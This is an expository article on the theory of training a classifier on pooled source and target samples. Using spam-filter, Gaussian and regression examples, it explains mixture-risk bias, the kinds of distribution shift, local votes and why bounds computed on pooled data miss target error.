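# Training a Classifier on Pooled Source and Target Data: Bias, Bounds and Corrections

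## What is the problem of learning from two samples?

Supervised machine learning uses labelled examples to build a classifier, a rule that assigns a label to an input. The standard theory assumes that the training examples and the cases the classifier will later label come from the same probability distribution, but often they don't. A learner may have a few labelled examples from the target, the distribution on which the classifier must perform well, and many from another distribution, the source. The obvious approach is to train on both samples together. The problem of learning from two samples is to determine whether this helps and how much weight to give each sample.

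*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) opens with a spam filter that an email provider has trained on a large collection of mail from its current users. A new user joins and marks a few messages. Everyone else's mail is the source, and the new user's mail is the target. Pooling the two should help if people broadly agree about what spam is, but each person receives a different mix of mail, and some people subscribe to newsletters that others consider junk. Feng and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2* of a course on transfer learning, give similar examples from medicine, with a rare condition alongside more common ones, and from education, with urban schools alongside affluent ones. For the arithmetic below, suppose the new user has labelled 100 messages and the provider holds 10,000 from other people.

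### Risk, and how well a sample estimates it

T is the target distribution and S is the source distribution. Each is a joint distribution over inputs x and labels y. The learner has n target examples and m source examples. Here, n = 100 and m = 10,000.

A loss is a number that scores one prediction. In classification, it is usually 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The risk of a classifier h is its expected loss, so R_T(h) is the fraction of the new user's mail that h would get wrong in the long run, and R_S(h) is the same for everyone else's mail. The learner can't observe a risk directly, but it can compute the empirical risk, which is the average loss on a sample and is written with a hat. If h gets 7 of the 100 target messages wrong, R̂_T(h) = 0.07. Empirical risk minimisation picks the classifier with the lowest empirical risk from a hypothesis class H, the set of classifiers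 the learner considers. For example, H might hold every linear rule that gives each of 1,600 words and phrases a score, adds up the scores and flags the message if the total passes a threshold.

A toy spam filter checks only whether a message contains the word "free". In the source, half of all mail is spam, and the word appears in 80% of spam and 20% of legitimate mail. A message with the word is then spam with probability 0.8, and a message without it is spam with probability 0.2. The Bayes classifier, which chooses the more probable label for every input, flags messages with the word and errs 20% of the time. No rule that uses only this input can do better.

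Excess risk is a classifier's risk minus the lowest attainable risk, and it depends on whether that minimum is taken over all classifiers or only those in H. A filter that flags nothing has source risk 0.5, which is 0.3 above the Bayes classifier's risk. If H contains only "flag everything" and "flag nothing", the same filter has no excess risk relative to H.

A richer class is more likely to contain a member that fits a small sample by luck. The VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) measures richness as the largest number of points, d, that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines can split three suitably placed points in the plane in every way but cannot do so for any four, so d = 3; for linear rules on 1,600 features, d = 1,601. Classical theory shows that, with high probability, empirical risk on n examples and true risk differ by at most on the order of √(d/n)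 for every member of the class at once, a property called uniform convergence. For the 1,600-feature filter and 100 messages, that quantity is 4, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. With 10,100 messages it is about 0.4. This drop is the reason for adding the source data, and it would be a real gain if all the messages came from T.

Rademacher complexity depends on the actual distribution of the inputs as well as on the class. Flip a fair coin for each input to get σᵢ = +1 or −1, code the classifier's outputs as +1 and −1, and see how closely the best member of H can match the flips:

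Rad_n(H) = E[ max over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢh(xᵢ) ]

Under Feng and Tian's convention, a class with a single member scores 0 on average, and a class that can produce every labelling of the sample scores 1. Crammer, Kearns and Wortman (2008), in *Learning from Multiple Sources*, use a factor of 2/n and take an absolute value, so the constants in the published bounds can't be compared without adjusting for the difference.

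### The rules to compare, and what a weight costs

Almost everything a learner might do with the two samples as wholes fits one formula: choose the h in H that minimises

αR̂_T(h) + uR̂_S(h), with u = 1 − α.

The total weight on the target sample is α and the total weight on the source is u, so each target example carries α/n and each source example u/m. Training on the target only means α = 1, and training on the source only means α = 0. Naive pooling treats all n + m examples alike, which makes α = n/(n + m). Otherwise the learner chooses α deliberately. (In the original papers the letters move around: Ben-David and colleagues write m for the total number of examples and β for n/(n + m), while Feng and Tian number the target 0 and the source 1.)

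Uneven weights cost precision. If independent losses have the same variance σ², a weighted average of them has variance σ²Σwᵢ², against σ²/n for a plain average of n. The effective sample size is therefore one divided by the sum of the squared weights, for weights that sum to one:

Σwᵢ² = n(α/n)² + m(u/m)² = α²/n + u²/m

n_eff = 1/(α²/n + u²/m)

With α = ½ in the spam example, the sum is 0.0025 + 0.000025 = 0.002525, and n_eff is about 396.

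| Rule | α | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Target only | 1 | 100 |
| Source only | 0 | 10,000 |
| Naive pooling | 0.0099 | 10,100 |
| Half the weight on each sample | 0.5 | 396 |

The 10,000 extra messages in the last row raise n_eff by far less than 10,000 because n_eff can never exceed n/α². At α = ½, even an infinite source sample would bring it only to 400.

The effective sample size, n_eff, also appears in an inequality that Ben-David and colleagues prove. For one fixed classifier, the chance that its weighted training error differs from its expected value by ε or more is at most 2exp(−2·n_eff·ε²). At ε = 0.1, this bound is 0.27 for the target sample alone and 0.0007 for the half-and-half weighting. However, the expected value is the mixture risk, αR_T + uR_S. Naive pooling has the largest effective sample size of any α, but in the spam example the risk it estimates puts 99%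 of its weight on other people's mail.

### How source and target can differ

How much that matters depends on what has changed between S and T. A joint distribution factorises in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y|x)P(x) = P(x|y)P(y)

In the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, Amos Storkey uses the two factorisations to distinguish the kinds of shift.

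Covariate shift means that P(x) differs while P(y|x) stays the same. Storkey's example is predicting lung cancer from smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how much people smoke, but not the risk for a person with given habits.

Label shift means that P(y) differs between source and target while P(x|y) stays the same. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) gives the example of an outbreak, where the source data come from the first weeks and the target data from after preventive measures began. Fewer people are infected in the later period, but their symptoms are the same. Label shift is also called prior probability shift or target shift, where "target" means the label, not the target data. According to *Doubly Flexible Estimation under Label Shift* (2023), covariate shift suits problems in which the input causes the label, and label shift suits problems in which the label causes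 the input, as diseases cause symptoms.

Posterior drift means that P(y|x) itself differs, as with the newsletter that one user wants and another reports as spam. Many papers call it concept shift or concept drift. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) notes that it can arise where a class has meaning only relative to some frame of reference (whether a flat counts as expensive, for example, depends on the city). This is the difficult case, because the source labels are then partly wrong for the target. It is probably also common. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) cites 2024 work by Liu and colleagues that found it to be the main contributor to lost performance across a wide range of real shifts.

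The categories overlap, because label shift generally changes P(y|x) too. If the spam rate in the toy filter example falls from 50% to 10%, while the word still appears in 80% of spam and 20% of legitimate mail, the probability that a message with the word is spam falls from 0.8 to 0.08/0.26, or about 0.31. Label shift changes P(y|x) only through the class rates, so with two classes there is just one unknown number, whereas unrestricted posterior drift can change P(y|x) separately at every input.

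### Why the inputs alone cannot settle it

Suppose the new user's mail has arrived unlabelled, and 26% of the messages contain the word, against 50% in the source. A large enough sample of inputs will show that something has changed, but not what. The same 26% could arise either because this user gets fewer messages with the word, though such messages are as likely to be spam as before (covariate shift), or because this user gets less spam (label shift).

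| In the new user's mail | Under covariate shift | Under label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Spam among messages with the word | 80% | 31% |
| Spam overall | 35.6% | 10% |
| Risk of flagging on the word | 20% | 20% |
| Risk of never flagging | 35.6% | 10% |
| Best rule | flag on the word | never flag |

The two assumptions also lead to different corrections. The learner multiplies each example's loss by an importance weight, which is the ratio of the example's target probability to its source probability. Under covariate shift, the ratio depends on the input, so the weight is 0.26/0.5 = 0.52 for messages with the word and 1.48 for the rest. Under label shift, it depends on the class, so the weight is 0.2 for spam and 1.8 for legitimate mail. Each set of weights gives the right target risk in its own column of the table but can give a badly wrong one in the other.

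Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove the general version in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even a learner who knows the source distribution and the distribution of target inputs exactly can identify an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy only if some assumption about the shift uniquely determines P(y|x) in the target. Their example uses two overlapping bell curves instead of a word, and there also, any method that is consistent under covariate shift estimates the error incorrectly under label shift, and vice versa.

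This is why the few target labels are so much more useful than their number suggests. About 26 of the new user's 100 labelled messages would contain the word, and roughly 21 of those would be spam under the first story and 8 under the second. Storkey makes the general point that even a few target labels carry a lot of information about the shift. The toy case is easy because it has one binary feature and only two stories to choose between. With 1,600 features and no short list of candidate shifts, 100 labels are much less informative.

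The discrepancy between source and target is the largest gap between R_T(h) and R_S(h) over all h in H. If H holds all four possible rules for the toy filter, the discrepancy is 0.144 under covariate shift and 0.4 under label shift, and "never flag" attains it in both cases. Negative transfer occurs when using the source leads to higher target risk than training on the target alone. Under label shift, for example, the 10,000 source messages outnumber the user's 100, so naive pooling flags on the word and errs on 20% of the new user's mail. Training on the target sample alone would usually lead to never flagging, which errs on 10%.

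### Where the problem came from

Economists met a version of this problem first. Heckman (1977), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, a working paper that became an *Econometrica* article in 1979, studied self-selected samples. A survey records a market wage only for women who work, and who works is not random. A regression on those women mixes up what determines wages with what determines working. Having children, for example, can appear to lower wages when it only affects who is in the sample. To correct for this, Heckman estimated each person's probability of inclusion and added a term computed from it to the regression, assuming that the errors are jointly normal. In data on women aged 30 to 44 from a 1967 survey, he found that selection affected estimates of labour supply, but he found little sign that it affected those of hourly wages.

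Selection that depends only on the inputs is a case of covariate shift. To correct for covariate shift, Hidetoshi Shimodaira proposed in 2000 to weight each training example by the ratio of test to training density at its input. Storkey's account of this work includes the objection that if the model can represent the true P(y|x), a change in P(x) gives no reason to alter the prediction at a given x. By this argument, weighting helps when the model is too simple to fit everywhere.

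Both lines of work corrected a single sample. Theory for combined samples began with Crammer and colleagues, who presented a first version of their paper in 2006. They considered several sources with the same input distribution but possibly different labels, and bounded the error of a learner that pools the sources nearest the target and weights every example equally. Adding a more distant source enlarges the sample but also raises the average disparity from the target, and their bound shows when to stop adding sources.

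In *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation*, Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues (2007) dropped both the shared input distribution and the equal weights. They described a choice between a "large but inaccurate" source sample and a "small but accurate" target one, and gave the first bound for a learner that minimises αR̂_T + uR̂_S. They also sketched a case in which weighting all source examples equally fails. The task is to predict a person's sex from height, and the source has more women than men. Equal weights put the boundary in the wrong place for the target, and giving the men more weight, to match the target's proportions, corrects this. Ben-David and colleagues extended the analysis in 2010 and worked out which α makes the bound smallest.

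## What does a pooled learner minimise?

In naive pooling, the learner adds up the losses on all n + m examples and divides by n + m. Sorting the examples by origin splits this average into two parts:

(total loss)/(n + m) = (n/(n + m)) R̂_T(h) + (m/(n + m)) R̂_S(h)

The target examples come from T, so the expected value of R̂_T(h) is R_T(h). In the same way, the expected value of R̂_S(h) is R_S(h). Expectations add, so the pooled average is an estimate of

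R_α(h) = αR_T(h) + uR_S(h), with α = n/(n + m) and u = m/(n + m).

Ben-David and colleagues prove the identity for any choice of α. This mixture risk is also the ordinary risk on the single mixture distribution P_α = αP_T + uP_S, which yields an example from T with probability α and from S with probability u. A pooled learner therefore does standard supervised learning well, but for the mixture rather than the target.

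Subtracting the target risk gives the bias:

R_α(h) − R_T(h) = u(R_S(h) − R_T(h))

The sample sizes affect the bias only through u, so doubling both samples makes the estimate of R_α more precise but leaves the bias unchanged. Adding only source data raises u and so increases the bias. With 100 target examples, u is 0.5 at m = 100, 0.9 at m = 900 and 0.99 at m = 10,000. *CTRL Your Shift* (2025), which concerns learning from many small datasets, similarly finds in its analysis of excess risk that a shift of a given strength does more harm when the source sample is much larger than the target sample, because the shifted data are then a larger share of the whole.

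If n stays fixed and m grows without limit, the target sample stops mattering. The mixture risk differs from the source risk by α|R_T(h) − R_S(h)|, which is at most α for every h, and α goes to zero. The sampling error in R̂_S also goes to zero for a class of finite VC dimension. The learner therefore ends up with the source's best classifier in H, or one of them if several tie. More source data will not reduce that classifier's excess risk on the target.

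### When the gap changes the choice

A biased estimate of risk can still lead to the best choice of classifier. Suppose R_S(h) = R_T(h) + 0.1 for every h in H, perhaps because noisier source labels hurt all classifiers equally. Then R_α(h) = R_T(h) + 0.1u. The pooled loss overestimates every classifier's target risk by the same amount, so it ranks the classifiers correctly, and the same classifier minimises R_α and R_T.

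Something close to this happened in 2019, when researchers built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs widely used to compare image classifiers. A prediction counted as correct if the right label was among the model's five best guesses. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports that, on one version of the new test set, the twelve leading models each lost between 0.5 and 1.0 percentage points of accuracy, and none moved more than one place in the ranking. Someone who used the old images to pick a model would have done almost as well on the new ones.

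In the label-shift version of the toy spam filter, the ranking does change. With 100 target messages and 10,000 source messages, the two rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Target risk | Source risk | Pooled risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag on the word | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Never flag | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.496 |

The pooled loss overstates the better rule's target risk by almost 0.4 but has no bias for the worse rule, so minimising it selects the worse rule.

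In general, suppose h beats h′ on the target by Δ_T, and h′ beats h on the source by Δ_S. The mixture risk favours h′ as soon as uΔ_S > αΔ_T. Under naive pooling u/α = m/n, so the condition becomes

mΔ_S > nΔ_T.

In the spam example Δ_T = 0.1 and Δ_S = 0.3. Against 100 target messages, 34 source messages already tip the balance.

The size of the discrepancy is therefore a poor guide to the harm from pooling. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, give an example with inputs on a line and classifiers that label everything to one side of a threshold t as positive. The source inputs are uniform between 0 and 2, the target inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the true threshold is ½ in both, with no noise. A classifier with its threshold at 1 errs on half of the target inputs but only a quarter of the source inputs. No threshold gives a larger difference,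 so the discrepancy is ¼. Yet t = ½ has zero error on both distributions, so it minimises the mixture risk at every α. Moving the true threshold towards 0 in both distributions raises the discrepancy towards ½, but pooling still does not bias the choice of classifier.

The learner is safe here because one classifier is best for both distributions. If h* minimises both R_T and R_S, it minimises any weighted sum of them. Hanneke and Kpotufe make a condition of this kind their main assumption, requiring the source's best classifier in H to have no excess risk on the target. They can drop the assumption only by adding that excess risk to their bound, and they describe this added term as necessary. The same excess risk is the floor for a pooled learner with unlimited source data.

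Whether a shift breaks the condition depends on whether it is covariate shift, label shift or posterior drift. Under covariate shift, it also depends heavily on the class H.

### Covariate shift: the bias comes from a restricted class

Write p_T(x) and p_S(x) for the densities of the inputs, that is, how often each distribution produces inputs near x. A labelled example from the mixture that lands at x may have come from either distribution, so its label probability is a weighted average:

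P_α(y|x) = [αp_T(x)P_T(y|x) + up_S(x)P_S(y|x)] / [αp_T(x) + up_S(x)]

Under covariate shift, P_T(y|x) and P_S(y|x) are equal, so the mixture's P(y|x), which is a weighted average of the two, is the same whatever the weights. The mixture therefore has the same Bayes classifier as the target at every input the target can produce. If H contains that classifier, it minimises the mixture's risk however much source data is added.

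The population bias, the bias that remains with unlimited data at fixed proportions, can therefore arise only if H does not contain the Bayes classifier. A learner with a restricted class must make errors on some inputs, and which ones depends on how often each kind of input occurs. Covariate shift changes these frequencies.

The smallest example has two inputs. Input a always has the label + and input b always has the label −. H contains only the two constant classifiers, "always +" and "always −". In the target, a makes up 30% of inputs; in the source, it makes up 90%. With n = 100 and m = 900, α = 0.1 and the expected share of a in the pooled sample is

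0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.84.

| Classifier | Target risk | Source risk | Pooled risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always + | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| Always − | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.84 |
| + on a, − on b (not in H) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pooled learner picks "always +" and errs on 70% of target inputs, when it could have erred on 30%. It would make the same choice on almost any sample, because the number of a's among the 1,000 examples has an expected value of 840 and a standard deviation of about 10, so the chance that it falls below 500 is negligible. The 100 target examples alone would almost certainly have led to the right choice, since the expected number of a's among them is 30, and 50 is more than four standard deviations away. The expected pooled share of a is 0.3 + 0.6u, where u is the fraction of examples that come from the source, so it passes one half at u = ⅓, or 50 source examples added to the 100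 target examples.

If H also includes the classifier in the last row, the shift no longer biases the choice, even though the source data and their weight are unchanged. That classifier makes no errors on either distribution, so it minimises the pooled loss for every n and m.

The same thing happens with less artificial classes. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) gives the standard illustration, a straight line fitted to a quadratic function. To see how large the effect can be, suppose y = x² without noise, with target inputs uniform between 0 and 1 and source inputs uniform between 1 and 2. The line with the lowest average squared error on the target is y = x − 1/6, with an error of about 0.006. The best line for the source is y = 3x − 13/6, which has the same error on the source but an error of 1.34 on the target. As m grows with n fixed,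 the pooled fit approaches the source line. The best line for x² depends on the distribution of inputs, which is why *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) defines its best linear approximation with respect to the target inputs.

When the model contains the true P(y|x), the source sample alone can be enough. Feng and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, consider linear regression with the same coefficients θ* and the same noise in both distributions. Least squares on m source examples estimates θ* to within an error of order 1/√m, so the extra squared error on the target is of order 1/m. They also give an argument for probability models in general. At each x, the expected log loss (minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observed label) is lowest when the model gives the true P(y|x). A parameter value that gives the true P(y|x) everywhere therefore minimises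 the expected loss at every x, and so also minimises its average over any distribution of x.

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) turns this into a rate. Fitting by maximum likelihood on the source alone gives a target excess risk of about Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/m, where I_T and I_S are the Fisher information matrices of the target and source. Each matrix measures how sharply the expected loss on its distribution rises as the parameters move away from the truth. The trace is large if the target depends on a direction in parameter space about which the source gives little information. The paper also proves a matching lower bound for any algorithm. So even in the good case, the source inputs must vary enough to determine the parameters, and the learner can't learn how to label b from a source that never produces b.

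Covariate shift can still harm a flexible model. Enlarging H raises its complexity, so the n + m examples determine its best member less precisely. The condition on H also depends on the loss. For 0–1 loss, it is enough that H contains the Bayes classifier. Log loss requires more, because H must be able to reproduce the probabilities P(y|x), and if it can't, the learner may compromise on the decision boundary as well. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* points out that over-parameterised and nonparametric models can also fail to contain the true function, and that systematic studies of this case were missing in 2023. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the understanding of how covariate shift and misspecification interact "fairly immature". If H can't be made rich enough,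 the learner can instead use importance weights to change the proportions of the inputs.

### Label shift: a richer class does not help

Label shift changes P(y|x), so the argument that pooling preserves the Bayes classifier fails. In one example, inputs labelled + follow the normal distribution N(+1, 1) and inputs labelled − follow N(−1, 1), in both source and target. Positives make up 90% of the source examples and half of the target examples. The sample sizes are again n = 100 and m = 900.

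Since each class looks the same in both distributions, mixing them changes only the class rate. The pooled positive rate is

π = 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.86.

The best classifier for a positive rate π predicts + wherever π times the density of the positive class exceeds 1 − π times the density of the negative class. The ratio of the two densities at x is e^(2x), so the boundary is at

x = ½ log((1 − π)/π).

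At π = 0.5 this is 0. At π = 0.86 it is ½ log(0.14/0.86), or about −0.91. A target example is misclassified if it is negative and falls above the threshold t, or positive and falls below it, so with equal class rates the target error is

½[Φ(−(t + 1)) + Φ(t − 1)],

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Moving t from 0 to −0.91 raises the error from 0.159 to 0.246. The errors also become lopsided. At t = 0, the classifier gets about 16% of each class wrong. At t = −0.91, it gets 46% of the negatives wrong and 3% of the positives.

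| Source weight u | Positive rate in the mixture | Threshold | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (target only) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.159 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | −0.42 | 0.180 |
| 0.9 (naive pooling here) | 0.86 | −0.91 | 0.246 |
| 1 (source only) | 0.90 | −1.10 | 0.279 |

Each of these thresholds is the Bayes classifier of its mixture, so a richer hypothesis class would not change them. Given enough data, a neural network that could represent any boundary would also put it at −0.91. In the two-input example, by contrast, adding one classifier to H fixed the problem completely.

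Changing the class rate has the same effect as changing the relative weight of the two kinds of error. The mixture risk is 0.86 times the error rate on positives plus 0.14 times the error rate on negatives, whereas the target gives each a weight of 0.5. The pooled learner therefore behaves as it would on the target if a missed positive counted about six times as much as a false alarm. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* proves a theorem that uses this equivalence to obtain cost-sensitive decisions by changing the proportion of negative examples in a training set. It also argues that such changes have little effect on the classifiers that standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods produce. Real learners may therefore respond to the class rate less than the population calculation implies, and a given algorithm may not reach the mixture's optimum at −0.91.

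How much the shift raises target error depends on how far the classes overlap. Jhawar and Wang (2026), in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, study the same model with class means ±μ and variance σ², for which the best threshold is (σ²/2μ) log((1 − π)/π). With μ = 3 and σ = 1, the pooled threshold moves only to −0.30, and the target error rises from 0.13% to 0.20%, because few inputs fall between the old boundary and the new one. Jhawar and Wang also point out that extra positives move the average input to the right but the best threshold to the left, so a learner who treats the change as a translation of all the data, and shifts the threshold with the mean, increases the error.

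Class weights can undo the change in the class rate.

### Posterior drift: votes at each location

Under unrestricted posterior drift, no single number describes the damage. Chen and Feng (2026), in *Reweighting for Transfer Classification*, keep track of it with what they call a local vote. The vote of a distribution D at x is its density times its label margin:

v_D(x) = p_D(x) × (P_D(+|x) − P_D(−|x))

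The margin is positive if + is the more probable label, negative if − is, and close to zero if the two are almost equally likely. The density measures how often D produces inputs near x. A distribution's vote at x can therefore be weak either because its labels there are uncertain or because it rarely produces such inputs.

The vote is also equal to the joint density of (x, +) minus the joint density of (x, −). Mixing two distributions mixes their joint densities in the same proportions, so the votes combine linearly:

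v_α(x) = αv_T(x) + uv_S(x)

The sign of v_α(x) gives the label that the mixture's Bayes classifier assigns to x. (The simple sum is the reason for multiplying by the density. The margins on their own don't add up like this unless both distributions have the same inputs.)

Chen and Feng take a location where the target vote is 0.2 and the source vote is −0.3. A target vote of 0.2 could mean a density of 0.4 with 75% positive labels, and a source vote of −0.3 could mean a density of 0.5 with 20% positive labels. The mixture vote is

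(1 − u)(0.2) + u(−0.3) = 0.2 − 0.5u.

It is positive, matching the target, for u below 0.4. At u = 0.4 the source and target contributions cancel, and above 0.4 the mixture's best label is wrong for the target.

For the general case, suppose the votes at x have opposite signs, and let r = |v_S(x)|/|v_T(x)| be the ratio of the opposing source vote to the target vote. Dividing the mixture vote by the target vote gives

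v_α(x)/v_T(x) = (1 − u) − ur.

The label survives as long as this is positive, which means u(1 + r) < 1. The critical source weight is therefore

u_c(x) = 1/(1 + r).

In the example, r = 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 and u_c = 0.4. Under naive pooling, u/α = m/n, so the label reverses once m exceeds n/r. With 100 target examples, 67 source examples are enough to reverse it at this location.

The condition for reversal also splits into three factors:

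(u/α) × (p_S(x)/p_T(x)) × (source margin/target margin, in absolute value) > 1

The learner controls only the first factor, u/(1 − u). Chen and Feng give a case where u = ⅓, the source density is three times the target density, and the margins are equal and opposite. The product is ½ × 3 × 1 = 1.5, so the source determines the label despite having the smaller share of the total weight. Here r = 3, and the learner would have to keep u below ¼ for the target to determine the label.

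The votes also explain the two earlier examples. Under covariate shift the margins are equal, so the votes never have opposite signs and no location reverses. A constant classifier must give a and b the same label, so its best label depends on the sum of the votes over both inputs. The target total is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 and the source total is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. These have opposite signs, so the best label can reverse, with r = 2 and a critical weight of ⅓, as found above.

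In the label-shift example, the critical weight depends on the location. The target's label is − at all four of these inputs:

| Input x | Target vote | Source vote | Critical source weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −0.024 | 0.169 | 0.12 |
| −0.5 | −0.111 | 0.081 | 0.58 |
| −0.9 | −0.166 | 0.019 | 0.895 |
| −1.2 | −0.178 | −0.007 | none, the source agrees |

Inputs next to the target's boundary switch class first, because the target's margin between the classes is smallest there. At u = 0.9, the reversal has just passed −0.9, which matches the pooled threshold of −0.91.

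Not every posterior drift causes reversals. *Transfer Learning for Classification under Decision Rule Drift* (2025) describes a strand of recent work on posterior drift that assumes the label probabilities differ between source and target but the Bayes classifier does not. For example, the source might give + a probability of 0.8 where the target gives it 0.55. Source and target then always favour the same label, so pooling does not change the Bayes classifier, just as under covariate shift. This assumption is convenient but strong, and the disputed newsletters in the spam example violate it.

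### Why one weight cannot suit every location

The source weight u is the same everywhere, but the critical weight varies by location. In this example, + is the target's more probable label at three locations, A, B and C. At A, the votes are those in Chen and Feng's first example. At B, the target vote is 0.1 and the source vote is −0.3, so r = 3. At C, + is also the source's more probable label, with probability 0.80 compared with 0.55 in the target. Both densities are 1, so the target vote is 0.1 and the source vote is 0.6.

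| Source weight u | Mixture vote at A | Mixture vote at B | Mixture vote at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | −0.05 | −0.10 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | −0.25 | −0.26 | 0.55 |

At u = 0.3, the mixture has the right label at A and C and the wrong one at B. Lowering u to 0.2 corrects B but shrinks the majority for the right label at C. The source is useful at C because the target probability there is only 0.55, so a handful of nearby target labels would often favour the wrong label. At u = 0.5, the right label has a clear majority at C, but A and B are both wrong. A learner restricted to one weight therefore has to trade accuracy at B against accuracy at C, and the best trade-off depends on how common each location is in the target and how serious a mistake there is.

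The table shows a second problem, which affects locations that keep the right label, such as B. The vote there is 0.02 when u = 0.2, a fifth of what it is in the target alone. Misclassifying B therefore adds very little to the mixture risk, so target guarantees derived from mixture accuracy can be weak even where no label has reversed.

Chen and Feng simulated the effect of the reversal on a trained classifier. The inputs lie around two spiral arms, and the more probable label depends on which arm is nearer. The source has the same inputs, but its boundary is rotated. With n = 50 and m = 1,000, they trained support vector machines, classifiers that can draw curved boundaries, and repeated the training on 100 fresh samples at each of three rotation angles. Pooling worked well with no rotation, but at 90 degrees it gave a higher target error than training on the 50 target examples alone.

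An experiment at 135 degrees compared naive pooling, for which u is about 0.95, with giving the source and target samples half the weight each. Both did badly. Where the source margin is the exact opposite of the target margin, the mixture vote is 1 − 2u times the target vote. With equal weights this is zero, so the mixture favours neither label, and the predictions in those regions changed from one training sample to the next. Under naive pooling it is about −0.9, and the classifiers repeatedly made the same wrong predictions. A pooled classifier whose predictions barely change when it is retrained on fresh data may therefore be consistently wrong for the target.

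## Why do penalties computed on pooled data not bound target error?

Learners usually guard against overfitting by adding a complexity penalty to the training loss or by checking the classifier on held-out data. Both methods assess how well the training loss predicts the loss on new examples from the same distribution. For a pooled sample, that distribution is the mixture of source and target, so a classifier can have a low penalized loss and a low held-out loss but still have a high target risk.

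### Where the standard argument stops

For N independent examples from a single distribution, the standard guarantee has the form

risk ≤ empirical risk + complexity penalty + confidence term,

and it holds for every h in H at once with probability at least 1 − δ. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, give one version in which the penalty grows with the VC dimension and another in which it is the Rademacher complexity.

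The Rademacher version has a short proof. Let Φ be the largest amount by which the risk of any h in H exceeds its empirical risk. Replacing one example changes Φ by at most 1/N, so by McDiarmid's inequality Φ is unlikely to be much above its expected value. To bound that expected value, we introduce a second sample drawn in the same way as the first. The risk of h is the expected value of its average loss on the second sample, so we can use that average loss in place of the risk. Each example in the first sample has a counterpart in the second with the same distribution, so swapping the two makes no difference on average. Deciding each swap by a coin flip then shows that the expected value of Φ is at most twice the Rademacher complexity.

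This proof doesn't need all the examples to come from one distribution. They only have to be independent, and each imaginary example has to match its partner. The argument therefore works on pooled data too, but the expected value of the imaginary sample's average loss is now the mixture risk R_α(h). Awasthi, Cortes and Mohri (2023), in *Best-Effort Adaptation*, carry out the steps for any fixed weights on the examples. For weights that sum to one, they arrive at

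R_α(h) ≤ R̂_α(h) + 2Rad_q(H) + √(log(1/δ)/(2n_eff)).

Here R̂_α is the weighted training loss, and Rad_q is the Rademacher complexity of the weighted losses. The target risk differs from the left-hand side by u(R_T(h) − R_S(h)), and no term on the right-hand side bounds that difference.

The two-input example from the previous section shows how far target risk can exceed a bound computed on pooled data. H contains only "always +" and "always −", and there are 100 target and 900 source examples. For a class of k classifiers, Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler margin, √(log(k/δ)/(2N)), which is 0.043 for k = 2, N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05. "Always +" has a training error of about 0.16, so the learner can state with 95% confidence that its risk on the mixture is at most about 0.20, but its target risk is 0.7. Ten times as many examples of each kind would reduce the margin to 0.014 without changing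 the target risk.

### Choosing a class, a penalty or a model on pooled data

Structural risk minimisation extends the guarantee to the choice of class. The learner takes a nested sequence of classes, adds a complexity penalty to the lowest training loss in each, and picks the class with the smallest total. On pooled data, that total bounds the mixture risk, so the learner prefers a richer class when it lowers the pooled training loss by more than it raises the penalty.

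Suppose H₁ contains the two constant classifiers and H₂ contains all four classifiers on the two inputs. Moving from H₁ to H₂ lowers the minimum mixture risk from 0.16 to 0 and the minimum target risk from 0.3 to 0. If the penalty for H₂ is 0.2 higher, the pooled learner stays in H₁ and errs on 70% of target inputs. A learner with access to target risk would switch to H₂, because the 0.3 reduction in risk exceeds the added penalty.

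Hanneke, Kpotufe and Mahdaviyeh (2023), in *Limits of Model Selection under Transfer Learning*, study the choice of hypothesis class for classification. Ordinary model selection balances the error of the best classifier in the class against the difficulty of finding it. With source data, the choice of class also changes the transfer distance between the source and target distributions. Hanneke et al. prove that a learner without information about the distributions can converge arbitrarily more slowly than one who knows the distances.

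A norm penalty, such as the one in ridge regression, pulls the fitted parameters towards zero, which may or may not bring them closer to the target's best values. Take a regression with one parameter and the same inputs, of mean square 1, in both distributions. The true slope is 1 in the target and 3 in the source, and the source's share of the mixture is u = 0.9. The mixture's best slope is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.8, and a penalty of κ times the squared slope changes it to 2.8/(1 + κ). Target error is lowest at κ = 1.8, but a learner who tunes κ on plenty of pooled data will choose a value near zero, since any shrinkage away from 2.8 raises the mixture risk. If the source slope were 0.5 instead, the mixture's best slope would be 0.55 and every positive κ would increase target error.

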